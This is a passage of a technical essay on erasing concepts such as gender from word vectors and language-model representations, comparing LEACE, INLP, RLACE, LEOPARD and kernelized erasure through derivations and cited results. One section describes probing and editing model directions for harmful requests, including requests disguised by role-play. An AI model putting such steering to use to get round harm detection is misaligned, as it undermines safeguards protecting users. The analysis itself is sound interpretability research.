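Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In the first set, the share of a word's neighbours that were male-biased correlated at 0.686 with the word's original bias after debiasing, down only slightly from 0.741 before. They concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

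These results show that gender occupies more than one direction, but they don't clearly show that the remaining gender information is nonlinear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so a flat boundary separates the two groups. If those groups match gender 92.5% of the time, a linear classifier could predict gender equally well. LEACE would remove that signal because it targets the difference between the class means rather than a direction taken from ten word pairs.

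Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) later tested one component, first names, in *It's All in the Name*. They changed the training text instead of the finished vectors. An existing method swaps words such as "man" and "woman", but one version leaves a pronoun unchanged when it refers to a named person, to keep sentences grammatical. In a sentence about Tom, a powerful executive, "he" therefore stays next to "executive". Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired the 2,500 most frequent male first names with 2,500 female ones of similar frequency and gender-specificity, and swapped those too.

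Swapping names reduced the purity of the gender clusters by an average of 49% across two collections of text. No method without name-swapping reduced this clustering, not even a projection method whose word lists contained the same names. First names therefore seem to account for one of the features covered by the gender label, and the remaining clustering suggests there are others. The comparison does not isolate names perfectly, because swapping them also changes the contexts of every other word.

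In BERT, gender cues can conflict. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) compared stereotypes about professions, gender marking on the word itself and cues in the surrounding sentence. The marking influenced BERT's representation more than the sentence did, and unmarked words tended towards the male side. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) inserted 470 different first names into biographies and asked a language model for the person's occupation. The model did better when the gender suggested by the name matched the occupation's stereotype. So a name and an occupation can carry conflicting gender information.

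Avitan and colleagues also measured how much the gender direction varies across a model's representation space. Directions fitted to small neighbourhoods differed from the direction fitted to all the data by 52 to 56 degrees on average. A bundle of correlated features would produce such differences if pronouns distinguish the classes in one neighbourhood and names in another. But so would a curved encoding or estimation error, which is large when a neighbourhood contains few examples.

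### Directions that change with context

A label can also cover several features because the network encodes the concept differently in different contexts. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, developed a method called CARE for this case. It fits one direction that all contexts share and, for each context, an extra direction perpendicular to the shared one. Its probe adds the two scores:

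score = w₀·h + rₑ·h + b,

where w₀ is the shared direction, rₑ is the extra direction for context e, and b is a constant.

They applied it to three concepts in four language models. For grammatical number, the contexts were simple phrases and phrases with a relative clause; for harmful requests, direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar framing; and for toxicity, the eight social groups that the statements were about. In the first two tasks, the context almost determined the label during training, and the researchers reversed that relationship in the hardest test.

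| Concept and model | Probe | Accuracy, relationship as in training | Accuracy, relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Ordinary linear | 93.2% | 19.2% |
| | Shared direction | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| | Shared plus extra | 99.7% | 85.9% |
| Number, Ministral-3B | Ordinary linear | 92.9% | 7.2% |
| | Shared direction | 99.0% | 79.4% |
| | Shared plus extra | 93.3% | 6.1% |
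| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | Ordinary linear | 94.5% | 46.5% |
| | Shared direction | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| | Shared plus extra | 96.7% | 43.4% |

The ordinary probes had mostly learned the context. The shared direction was far more robust, and it transferred to a new set of harmful and harmless requests, where it reached 79.7% accuracy compared with 66.5% for the best competing method. This is good evidence that each concept has a component shared across contexts. The evidence for separate, context-specific components is weaker, because adding the extra direction barely helped in GPT-2 and made results much worse in the other two models, where it seems to have captured the context instead of the concept.

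The extra directions had a larger effect when the researchers used them to change a model's behaviour. They measured the ratio of the original answer's likelihood to the opposite answer's after the edit, so a value below 1 means the edit succeeded. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 15 and with the relationship reversed, the ratio was 2.76 when they edited only the shared direction and 0.76 when they edited the extra directions too. Some of that improvement could come from making a larger edit.

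Karlekar and colleagues did not test erasure, but we can work out what their picture implies. Let y be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let e be 1 for direct requests and −1 for disguised ones, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose that

h = y w₀ + ye r + e u,

where w₀, r and u are perpendicular and u encodes the context. The direction for harm is then w₀ + r in direct requests and w₀ − r in disguised ones. Over the whole dataset, the class means differ only along w₀, and LEACE removes it. The coordinates ye and e remain, and their product is y. This is the four-quadrant picture again, although within each context the concept is perfectly linear.

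### Erasing the components together

If the leftover comes from a bundle, a researcher should be able to remove it by labelling the component features and erasing all of them at once. Suppose that the features f₁ to fₖ make up the bundle and that all other features, taken together, are independent of it. Giving LEACE all k labels together imposes one condition for each label:

Σ Pwⱼ Cov(fⱼ, fᵢ) = 0 for every i, where the sum runs over all j in the bundle.

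If no component is an exact linear function of the others, the only solution is Pwⱼ = 0 for every component. The erased representation then doesn't depend on the bundle at all, so even a nonlinear probe can do no better than chance. This erasure removes at most k dimensions, and exactly k if the directions are linearly independent. It removes two in the sub-feature example and two in the triangle, where any two of the three features determine the third.

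For the biographies, a researcher could label pronouns, the gender associated with the first name, gendered nouns and the occupation's gender stereotype, fit a single eraser to all these labels, and train a new nonlinear probe to predict gender. If this explanation is right, the probe's accuracy should fall close to chance after the eraser has removed about as many directions as there are components. The test needs a control that removes the same number of directions without using the component labels, because Saillenfest and Lemberger found that gender becomes steadily harder to recover as their nonlinear eraser keeps fewer dimensions.

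Successful joint erasure would not rule out superposition, because it also removes dependent features that overlap. But if many components shared a few dimensions, the eraser would need to remove noticeably fewer directions than there were components.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran an experiment close to this one. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They used sparse autoencoders to break the language model's internal vectors into features, and a person judged from each feature's behaviour whether it was relevant to profession. On new data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, removing the features judged irrelevant lowered the rate at which the classifier's output matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0% and raised its accuracy on profession from 61.9%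 to 88.5%.

So a set of interpretable features accounted for most of the classifier's reliance on gender. This result is weaker than the prediction, because the researchers measured only what an existing classifier used. A new nonlinear probe might still have found gender in what was left.

A critic could object that this explanation can fit any result. If gender is still recoverable after four components are erased, its defenders can propose a fifth, and keep adding more until no dimensions remain and erasure must succeed. They could even call the distance from the centre of a ring another feature. The objection has force because extra directions can improve a fit without corresponding to separate components. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that sets of directions captured contrasts in new topics better than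 a single line between class means did, but they caution that the additional directions may reflect topic or wording.

A component counts as part of gender only if a researcher can say what it is, label it without consulting the gender label, and show on new data that a linear probe can detect it. One method in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects the features that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted concept, which is reasonable for comparing autoencoders. Choosing components that way here would make this test circular, because a feature would qualify as part of gender merely by helping to predict it.

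The explanation can be proven wrong if its components are fixed in advance. For example, annotators might label every gender cue they can find, and an eraser might remove them all. If a probe can still identify gender in new biographies, the explanation fails. Anyone who then defends it by proposing another cue would have to name that cue and show, on further data, that erasing it removes the remaining gender information.

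## What removing more linear directions shows

Labelling every component of a concept takes a lot of work. An easier experiment is to keep removing unlabelled directions until probes fail, and to treat the number removed as a sign of how the network stores the concept. The experiment measures how many directions must be removed before linear probes fail, and how many before nonlinear probes fail as well.

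When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they concluded from the first number that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a ball's direction of motion spanned tens of roughly orthogonal components in networks that process video. They took this as evidence that the networks spread the information out instead of keeping it in a compact variable.

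### What each explanation predicts

LEACE can't be used for this kind of counting, because running it a second time on the same data changes nothing, whichever explanation is right. On fresh data, a second run can only remove signal that the first missed because of sampling error.

That signal can be strong. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated a representation with 1,024 independent coordinates and a label that depended only on the first. They applied mean projection and trained a linear probe on fresh data. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 when they estimated the means from 100 examples and 0.572 when they used 8,000. Removing the first coordinate itself reduced it to 0.499. Someone counting erasure passes on small samples could easily conclude that the label occupied many directions.

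INLP can need several rounds even without sampling error, and the three explanations give the following predictions for it and for nonlinear probes.

| Explanation | Rounds of INLP until linear probes fail | Further dimensions to remove after LEACE until nonlinear probes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, independent features | One or more | None |
| Superposition, dependent features | One or more | At most the dimensions that the related features span |
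| Nonlinear structure | Depends only on the linear part | Enough to flatten the shape: one for the circle of weekdays, about five for the character-count curve |
| Several correlated features | One or more | Roughly one per remaining component |

The middle column barely helps distinguish the explanations. INLP reaches linear guardedness only when the difference between the class means lies within the span of the directions it has removed. If the first classifier points along that difference, one round is enough, however many features are involved. In the earlier example, a label covers 30 perpendicular features, each matching it on 90% of inputs. The best classifier weights all 30 equally, and the class means differ equally along them, so INLP stops after one round. It also needs only one round for the three independent features at 120° to each other, even though their directions overlap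 heavily.

### One feature that takes two rounds

INLP can also take more rounds than a concept has directions. Jin and colleagues give a very small example. Let S and N be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and N is irrelevant to it. The representation is

X = (S + aN, N),

where a is a fixed number. This is a linear encoding in which S has the direction (1, 0) and N has the direction (a, 1), so the two directions overlap unless a is 0.

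The best classifier has the weights (1, −a), because (S + aN) − aN = S. It predicts the label perfectly, and INLP projects its weight vector out. What remains lies along the perpendicular direction (a, 1), and the dot product of X with that direction is

a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N.

This score still contains S. At a = 1 it is S + 2N, which has a correlation of 1/√5 with S, or about 0.45. For two normal variables with this correlation, the signs agree with probability

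½ + arcsin(1/√5)/π ≈ 0.648.

A new classifier is therefore right about 65% of the time. No other shear gives a higher accuracy, because the correlation is highest when a is 1 or −1. INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and destroys N along with the label.

Either mean projection or LEACE would have removed the label information in a single edit. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to 0 and leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label. LEACE returns (aN, N), so it subtracts S and leaves N unchanged. LEACE and INLP both measure S with the weights (1, −a), but LEACE subtracts it along (1, 0), the direction in which the network added it. INLP subtracts it along (1, −a), so some of S survives.

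Although the overlap makes the second round necessary here, this isn't evidence for superposition, because correlation has the same effect without any overlap. If S and N have perpendicular directions and a correlation of 0.45, the best classifier uses only S. Projecting out S's direction leaves N, which predicts the label with the same 65% accuracy.

The blog post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes a similar result when removing gender from a middle layer of GPT-2. After one classifier's direction was removed, a new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%. Removing a single direction found by RLACE, a method that trains a projection and a classifier against each other, lowered accuracy to about 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.6. In the example from Jin and colleagues, the classifier's direction and the direction of S also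 have a cosine similarity of 0.6 when a is 4/3.

Ravfogel, who led the work on both INLP and RLACE, commented on the post that this had surprised the developers too. RLACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. Ravfogel added that INLP has to remove many dimensions even on its training data, so a failure to generalise can't explain why it needs to remove so many.

### The count depends on the coordinates

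Jin and colleagues prove that a version of INLP takes one round when a is 0 and two rounds for every other value of a, not only for a = 1. This version fits its classifiers by least squares, with or without a penalty on large weights, and stops only when the fitted weights are exactly zero. Changing a doesn't change the information in X, because anyone who knows a can recover S and N from X. For every value of a, one linear combination of the coordinates contains everything relevant to the label, and an edit that removes one dimension makes the representation independent of the label. The number of rounds therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the concept.

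The discrepancy grows with the number of dimensions. The researchers also tested eight-dimensional representations in which the target depended on two dimensions, removing one direction at a time. The procedure stopped after two rounds when they mixed the coordinates by rotation alone, but when the mixing also stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, it took eight rounds in every trial, removing all eight dimensions. Measuring angles and lengths relative to the data's covariance, which amounts to whitening the data first, reduced the number of rounds to two in every trial.

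A practical stopping rule might end the process while a faint signal remains, so an exact theorem could exaggerate the problem. To check this, Jin and colleagues applied Joseph and colleagues' published procedure to artificial data. The probe had to predict an angle as a sine and a cosine. These two values replaced S, and two noise values replaced N, giving a four-dimensional representation. Each round removed both of the probe's directions. The loop stopped when a new probe's R² on held-out data fell below 0.1 or its average error exceeded 80 degrees. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, with at most eight rounds.

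| Examples | a | Runs with a second round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 9 of 20 | 1.80 |
| 500 | 1 | 8 of 20 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15 of 20 | 2.95 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 5.75 |

With 4,000 examples, the loop also stopped after one round in every run at a = 0.25, but it took at least two rounds in every run at the five larger values tested, from 0.5 to 2. With 500 examples, the small sample size alone often caused a second round.

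The last row shows most clearly why the number of rounds is a poor way to count dimensions. At two directions per round, 5.75 rounds would suggest more than 11 directions in a space that has only four. The count can exceed four because the procedure removes each probe's raw weights, which can include parts of directions that earlier rounds already removed.

The same sensitivity appears in a real network. Jin and colleagues took representations of photographs from V-JEPA 2, one of the video models in the study by Joseph and colleagues, and erased information about whether a hand was touching an object. They repeated the erasure after applying invertible maps that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. Before erasure, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.822 with or without the maps. After ten removals, newly trained probes averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776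 in the stretched ones. AUROC was higher with the maps in all 25 paired comparisons. In a separate check, rotating the representations made no difference.

I don't see a strong reason why a trained network's original coordinates should be the right ones for counting how many directions a concept has. The next layer usually begins by multiplying the representation by a learned matrix, and a different matrix would compensate exactly for any invertible linear change. One could argue that the network's own coordinates are not arbitrary, and Jin and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to study a representation in those coordinates, provided that one says so. They also don't challenge the other evidence that Joseph and colleagues offer, which is that motion directions are arranged in a circle and that controlling them requires changing dozens of dimensions at once.

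A long INLP run shows that a label stayed linearly predictable through many rounds of removing the directions that linear classifiers used to predict it. The length of a run is not evidence of how many features the concept has or whether the network has crowded them together.

### What the later rounds remove

The INLP run on GloVe vectors that left gender 85.0% recoverable lasted 35 rounds, more than linear guardedness required. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared methods on these vectors, INLP took 14 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's performance to the level mean projection reached in one. With neutral words as a third class, INLP took 12 rounds.

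The rounds after that seemed at first to improve the word vectors. The correlation between the vectors' similarity and people's similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999 rose from 0.373 before erasure to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after mean projection. Most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when the linear classifier was already close to chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, with higher-variance directions more likely to be drawn, and repeated this 500 times.

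| Directions removed | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 by INLP | 0.489 |
| 8 by INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 |
| 35 random | 0.447 |

The improvement came mostly from removing dimensions of any kind. On a test of stereotyped associations between words, random projections after mean projection again had about the same effect as the full INLP run, although random projections alone did not. The extra rounds also disturbed the rest of the space. INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while mean projection changed 8.

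The 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP is not evidence for or against the explanation based on correlated features. Once the class means are equal, the linear classifier has no signal to guide it towards the separate directions for names, pronouns and so on, so its direction depends largely on noise in the sample. INLP can then remove the remaining components only by luck. The result is not evidence for or against a ring or a curve either, since those also give a linear classifier no signal.

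Even the early rounds can remove the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a representation with separate coordinates for a task, such as predicting someone's profession, and for a concept to be erased, such as gender. Even if the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly, a classifier that maximises its margin (the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples) will give weight to the profession coordinates when they help separate those examples. Its direction is then slanted, as in the example with S and N. Projecting it out mixes gender into the profession coordinates, and later projections cannot undo the mixing. If the rounds continue long enough, they can destroy the whole representation.

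To measure this problem, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on data in which the concept never varied. The classifiers could not rely on the concept, so ideal erasure should not have changed their accuracy. The researchers then ran INLP on data in which the task and the concept were correlated to varying degrees. On artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy ended below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

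Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one set of artificial sentences, the task label and the concept agreed 80% of the time. Task accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. Changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

Linear erasure may also create patterns of its own. Johansson, in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that projection methods tend to place each example near examples with the opposite label, so that one can sometimes reconstruct the labels by grouping together points that are far apart. Part of the reason is easy to derive for exact mean projection. Put the shared mean at zero. The n examples of one class then add up to zero, so the average of all of them except x is −x/(n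 − 1). Its dot product with x is

−‖x‖² / (n − 1),

which is negative, whereas the average of the other class is zero and has a dot product of zero with x. Each example is therefore slightly less similar to its own class than to the other.

This artefact could in principle account for some of what a nonlinear probe finds, and it would fit none of the three explanations. But it is unlikely to be the source of the 98.6% accuracy for gender in BERT. The effect shrinks as n grows, and there are hundreds of thousands of biographies. The derivation also applies only to examples used to fit the eraser.

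### How many dimensions must go before nonlinear probes fail

To find directions that matter to nonlinear probes, an eraser needs a criterion that goes beyond class means. LEOPARD, the nonlinear method that Saillenfest and Lemberger compared with LEACE, uses the whole distribution of each class. Its edit is still linear, an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions, where r is set by the user. Training chooses which dimensions to keep by making the class distributions as similar as possible after the projection.

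LEOPARD writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD².

The first term pushes the columns of U towards being perpendicular and having length 1, and γ sets its weight. For two classes, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity between pairs within the first class, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between examples from different classes. The similarity of two points is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 along a Gaussian curve as they move apart. With this similarity, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no probe of any kind could tell the classes apart.

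A cascaded version first applies LEACE with an orthogonal projection, then trains LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. The table gives results for BERT's 768-dimensional representations of the biographies, where chance for gender is 53.5%.

| Dimensions kept | Gender, LEOPARD alone | Gender, cascaded | Occupation, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 600 | 95.6% | 86.3% | 76.7% |
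| 450 | 92.8% | 76.2% | 74.7% |
| 300 | 88.9% | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| 150 | 82.1% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 69.0% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Even the cascaded version had to remove about 500 dimensions before the nonlinear probe came within seven points of chance. The probe's accuracy declined gradually. Having fewer dimensions doesn't fully explain the decline, because with 300 dimensions left, the probe had lost about four fifths of its advantage over guessing for gender, while a classifier for occupation had lost less than a fifth of its own. Some of the probe's remaining advantage may come from information about occupation, since a probe that can identify nurses and surgeons can predict gender somewhat better than chance.

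Gender in GloVe vectors disappeared sooner. With the cascaded version, the probe's accuracy was 87.3% when 275 of the 300 dimensions remained, 65.2% with 200 and 51.8% with 125. The dialect of tweets persisted longest. Those vectors also began with 300 dimensions, and the probe still reached 80.4% with 150 left and 57.2% with only 15, where guessing gives 50%.

Independent features in superposition fit these numbers worst, because exact erasure with LEACE should have left nothing to find. A single low-dimensional shape does not fit well either. If BERT stored gender on something like the six-dimensional character-count curve, the 17 further dimensions that the cascaded version removed to reach 750 should have been more than enough, yet accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 97.1%. This result is also hard to explain with a short list of correlated features, such as pronouns, first names, gendered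 nouns and occupation. A long list of weaker cues would fit better, and so would many dependent features in superposition, which would also have to span a large part of the space.

Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest another explanation, at least for the tweets. They say that linear projections are inherently limited when the network encodes a concept nonlinearly, and that strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace. They could be right, but the nonlinear structure would have to extend over hundreds of dimensions, which might happen if the network combined many pairs of features. A simpler explanation is that dialect involves many separate spellings, words and constructions, so the network may encode it in many linear features, which would also be hard to erase.

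The numbers are only upper limits on how many dimensions must be removed, because LEOPARD may not find the best ones. The difference between its two versions suggests that it often doesn't. With 300 dimensions left, gender was 88.9% recoverable after LEOPARD alone and 63.1% after the cascaded version. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the gap to trouble removing strong linear signals, which LEACE removes exactly with a single dimension. A search that has trouble with such a prominent direction could miss others too. FaRM, a nonlinear eraser they ran for comparison, reduced gender recovery to 58.8% while its output still had 759 dimensions, although occupation accuracy dropped to 55.6%. The need to remove hundreds of dimensions may therefore result partly from using a projection.

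Accuracy also understates the early progress. Description length rose from 15.7 kilobits after LEACE to 48.7 with 750 dimensions left, and levelled off at about 193. The cascaded version reached half of the total increase after removing roughly 80 dimensions. The first few dozen directions clearly mattered, even though a probe with enough data could still recover the concept without them.

Comparing LEOPARD with the joint erasure of labelled gender cues described earlier, with both removing the same number of dimensions, would help to show how much of this is due to the search. If accuracy at predicting gender fell close to chance after the joint erasure but stayed above 95% after LEOPARD, the hundreds of dimensions would be the result of a poor search, and a short list of features would again be a plausible explanation.

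## What erasure in a kernel space shows

A projection can only remove directions of the original space, so if a network stores a concept as a distance or as a product of two features, the projection has to remove every dimension used to compute it. Kernelized erasure is meant to avoid removing so much. It maps the representations into a larger feature space whose coordinates include quantities such as squares and products, erases the concept linearly there, and maps the result back. The squared distance that defines a ring is a weighted sum of coordinates in the larger space, so a linear method can target it directly.

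### What each explanation predicts

If the features are linear, the representation is h = Wf, where f is the list of feature values and each column of W is a feature's direction. Among the inputs of one class z, the covariance matrix of the representation is then

Cov(h | z) = W Cov(f | z) Wᵀ.

If the features have different variances or correlations in the two classes, the covariance of the representations generally differs too, whether or not the feature directions overlap. For example, an on-off feature that is active with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so a feature that is never active in one class and active half the time in the other has variances of 0 and 0.25. LEACE leaves most of the difference in covariance in place. If dependent linear features account for the leftover information, much of it should lie in the class covariances, and an eraser that equalises them should remove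 much of it.

Erasure in a kernel space may not remove everything. Activation rates of 10% and 90% both give a variance of 0.09, which is why the covariances matched in the example of a label covering 30 features. The classes still differ in skew. For a feature with activation rate q, the average cubed deviation from its class mean is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), which is 0.072 at a rate of 10% and −0.072 at 90%. A cubic probe can detect this difference, though a quadratic one can't.

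The nonlinear-structure explanation makes a more selective prediction. If the concept has a definite shape, erasure should work only in a kernel space whose coordinates can describe that shape.

For a ring, the two predictions are the same. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r have a variance of r²/2 along each axis, so circles of radius ½ and 1 have variances of 0.125 and 0.5. Equalising the covariances and erasing with a quadratic kernel both target this difference. Successful quadratic erasure would therefore be consistent with both a ring and dependent linear features. Failure would count against a simple ring and against dependent features whose variances differ between the classes, provided that the eraser itself worked properly.

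### A game between a projection and a classifier

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether any single kernel could remove gender completely. They took the male-biased and female-biased GloVe vectors from the INLP experiment, left out the neutral words and scaled every vector to length 1. They used 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for validation and 4,500 for testing.

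Their method builds on RLACE, which plays a game between a projection P and a linear classifier with weights θ:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

Here xₙ is the vector for word n, yₙ is its label and ℓ is the classifier's loss. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. Projections that remove one direction don't form a convex set, which makes the game hard to solve. The method therefore also allows weighted averages of such projections during training.

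A kernel κ(x, y) is a measure of similarity that equals a dot product Φ(x)·Φ(y) in some feature space, where Φ is the map into that space. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to

Φ(x) = (1, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂).

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many dimensions. The game depends on the word vectors only through their dot products, so one can replace each dot product with a kernel value and play the game in the feature space without computing Φ.

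Playing the game with exact kernel values takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of words. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used the Nyström approximation, which gives each word a list of 1,024 numbers whose dot products approximate the kernel values. They then played the ordinary linear game on these lists and removed one direction. Removing one direction can be enough because, by the equal-means theorem, no linear classifier in the feature space can do better than a constant guess once the projection has removed the difference between the two class means there.

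The result is still a list of 1,024 kernel features, not a word vector with 300 coordinates. To get back, the researchers trained a network F with two hidden layers to turn each original vector into an edited one. Its training minimises

‖PΦ(x) − Φ(F(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(F(x))‖².

The left-hand term measures how far the edited vector's kernel features are from the erased ones. The right-hand term measures how much the edited vector still extends along the erased direction.

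### The protection does not transfer

Erasure worked inside the kernel space. A linear classifier trained on the erased features scored 50.59%, where always guessing the larger class gives 50.58%. Ravfogel and colleagues then mapped the erased features back to word vectors and trained new classifiers on them. Some used the eraser's kernel, some used other kernels, and one was a network with a single hidden layer. Before erasure, classifiers with any of these kernels had identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

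| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, average | Same kernel, range across settings | One-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | one setting | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 49–93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 49–89% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 62–88% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | one setting | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | one setting | 97% |

The network recovered gender equally well whichever kernel the eraser had used, including the linear one. Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel raised recovery to 98%. Linear classifiers did worse, at 54% to 65%, and sigmoid ones stayed at 49%. The researchers had proposed that a single kernel might capture gender completely, but concluded that their results did not support this.

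The averages conceal how much the settings matter. The polynomial kernel is (γ x·y + α)ᵈ. When γ was 0.05, the same kernel recovered gender with 49% accuracy in all six settings, but with γ at 0.15 and d at 3 it reached 88% to 93%. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose from 49% to 68% to 89% as γ increased from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.2. Small values of γ make a kernel nearly linear for vectors of length 1. For example,

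(0.05 x·y + 1)² = 1 + 0.1(x·y) + 0.0025(x·y)²,

so the quadratic term is at most a fortieth of the size of the linear one. The method protected best where the kernel differed least from a linear kernel.

Nonlinear kernels brought no clear benefit on a test of bias either. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much more strongly male first names than female ones were associated with scientific rather than artistic fields. Erasure reduced the effect size from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the kernel, and the linear kernel gave 0.74. None of the kernels did much damage to the rest of the information in the word vectors, whose correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396.

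### From nonlinear recovery to nonlinear encoding

Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly because kernel classifiers could recover it after linear erasure. This evidence supports only the weaker claim that the relation between vector and label is nonlinear after the linear part is removed. Dependent linear features also leave such a relation. For example, with three directions at 120° and exactly one active feature, LEACE prevents linear probes from recovering the concept, but the absolute value of the remaining coordinate reveals it completely.

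The labels also make the inference hard to defend for these data. They record only a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he", so whatever survives erasure must come from other properties correlated with that position, such as being a first name or an occupation. GloVe could encode those properties as separate linear features, in a curved arrangement, or both ways.

The failure to transfer may not rule out a simple shape for gender, such as a ring. The 97% is evidence against a ring only if erasure with a quadratic kernel would have removed one. There is reason to doubt that kernelized erasure removes a concept even when the concept's shape matches the kernel.

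### Linear erasure one level up

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attribute the failure to the method. Linear erasure in a kernel space stops linear classifiers in that space but not classifiers that use nonlinear patterns among the kernel features, just as ordinary linear erasure doesn't stop a nonlinear probe. They add that the procedure would guarantee full independence only if the kernel map made the data approximately Gaussian, because zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables but not in general.

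The four-quadrant picture, with its clusters at (±1, ±1), shows how this can happen. With the quadratic kernel above, the label corresponds to the single feature √2 x₁x₂. Erasing that feature sets it to 0 for every input and makes the classes linearly indistinguishable. But the features √2 x₁ and √2 x₂ remain, and multiplying them recovers the label.

The erased features also can't be mapped back to the plane exactly, because no point has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0. F can only approximate them. Neither paper calculates the result, but the expression that F minimises has a single minimum for each cluster, and F moves (1, 1) to about (0.69, 0.69). All four clusters move towards the origin but stay in their own quadrants, so even the quadratic kernel used for the erasure would recover the label perfectly.

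A concept with the structure that a kernel describes can therefore survive the procedure, so the 97% is much weaker evidence of complicated structure in GloVe. Ravfogel and colleagues checked the map back and found an average relative error of only 1.8% in the kernel features. But the part of those features that carries gender may be just as small, so the low error is not very reassuring.

### QLEACE and the covariance prediction

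Quadratic information can also be targeted without a kernel. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* extends the equal-means theorem from linear predictors to polynomials. If every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in each class, then under a convex loss no polynomial of degree N predicts the label better than the best constant guess. The converse holds for cross-entropy. When N is 2, the condition is that the classes have equal means and covariances.

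QLEACE, the eraser that the paper derives from this, meets the condition by applying a different affine map to each class:

Tₖ(x) = Aₖ(x − mₖ) + m, where Aₖ = Σₖ^(−½) (Σₖ^½ Σ Σₖ^½)^½ Σₖ^(−½).

Here mₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of class k, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance that every class will share, with Σ chosen so that the points move as little as possible. In one dimension, QLEACE shifts each class to the common mean and rescales it so that its standard deviation equals the average over the classes. The formula for Aₖ is the matrix version of this rescaling.

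If the classes are equally common, QLEACE turns circles of radius ½ and 1 into two circles of radius ¾, and no probe of any kind can tell them apart. QLEACE can leave more information behind when linear features are dependent. In the example of animals and dogs, LEACE left a value of 0 for inputs without an animal and ±½ for inputs with one. With added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best possible classifier is right about 99% of the time when the classes are equally common. QLEACE then gives both classes the same variance, but inputs without an animal form one broad cluster and inputs with one form two narrow clusters, so the best possible classifier is still right about 79% of the time.

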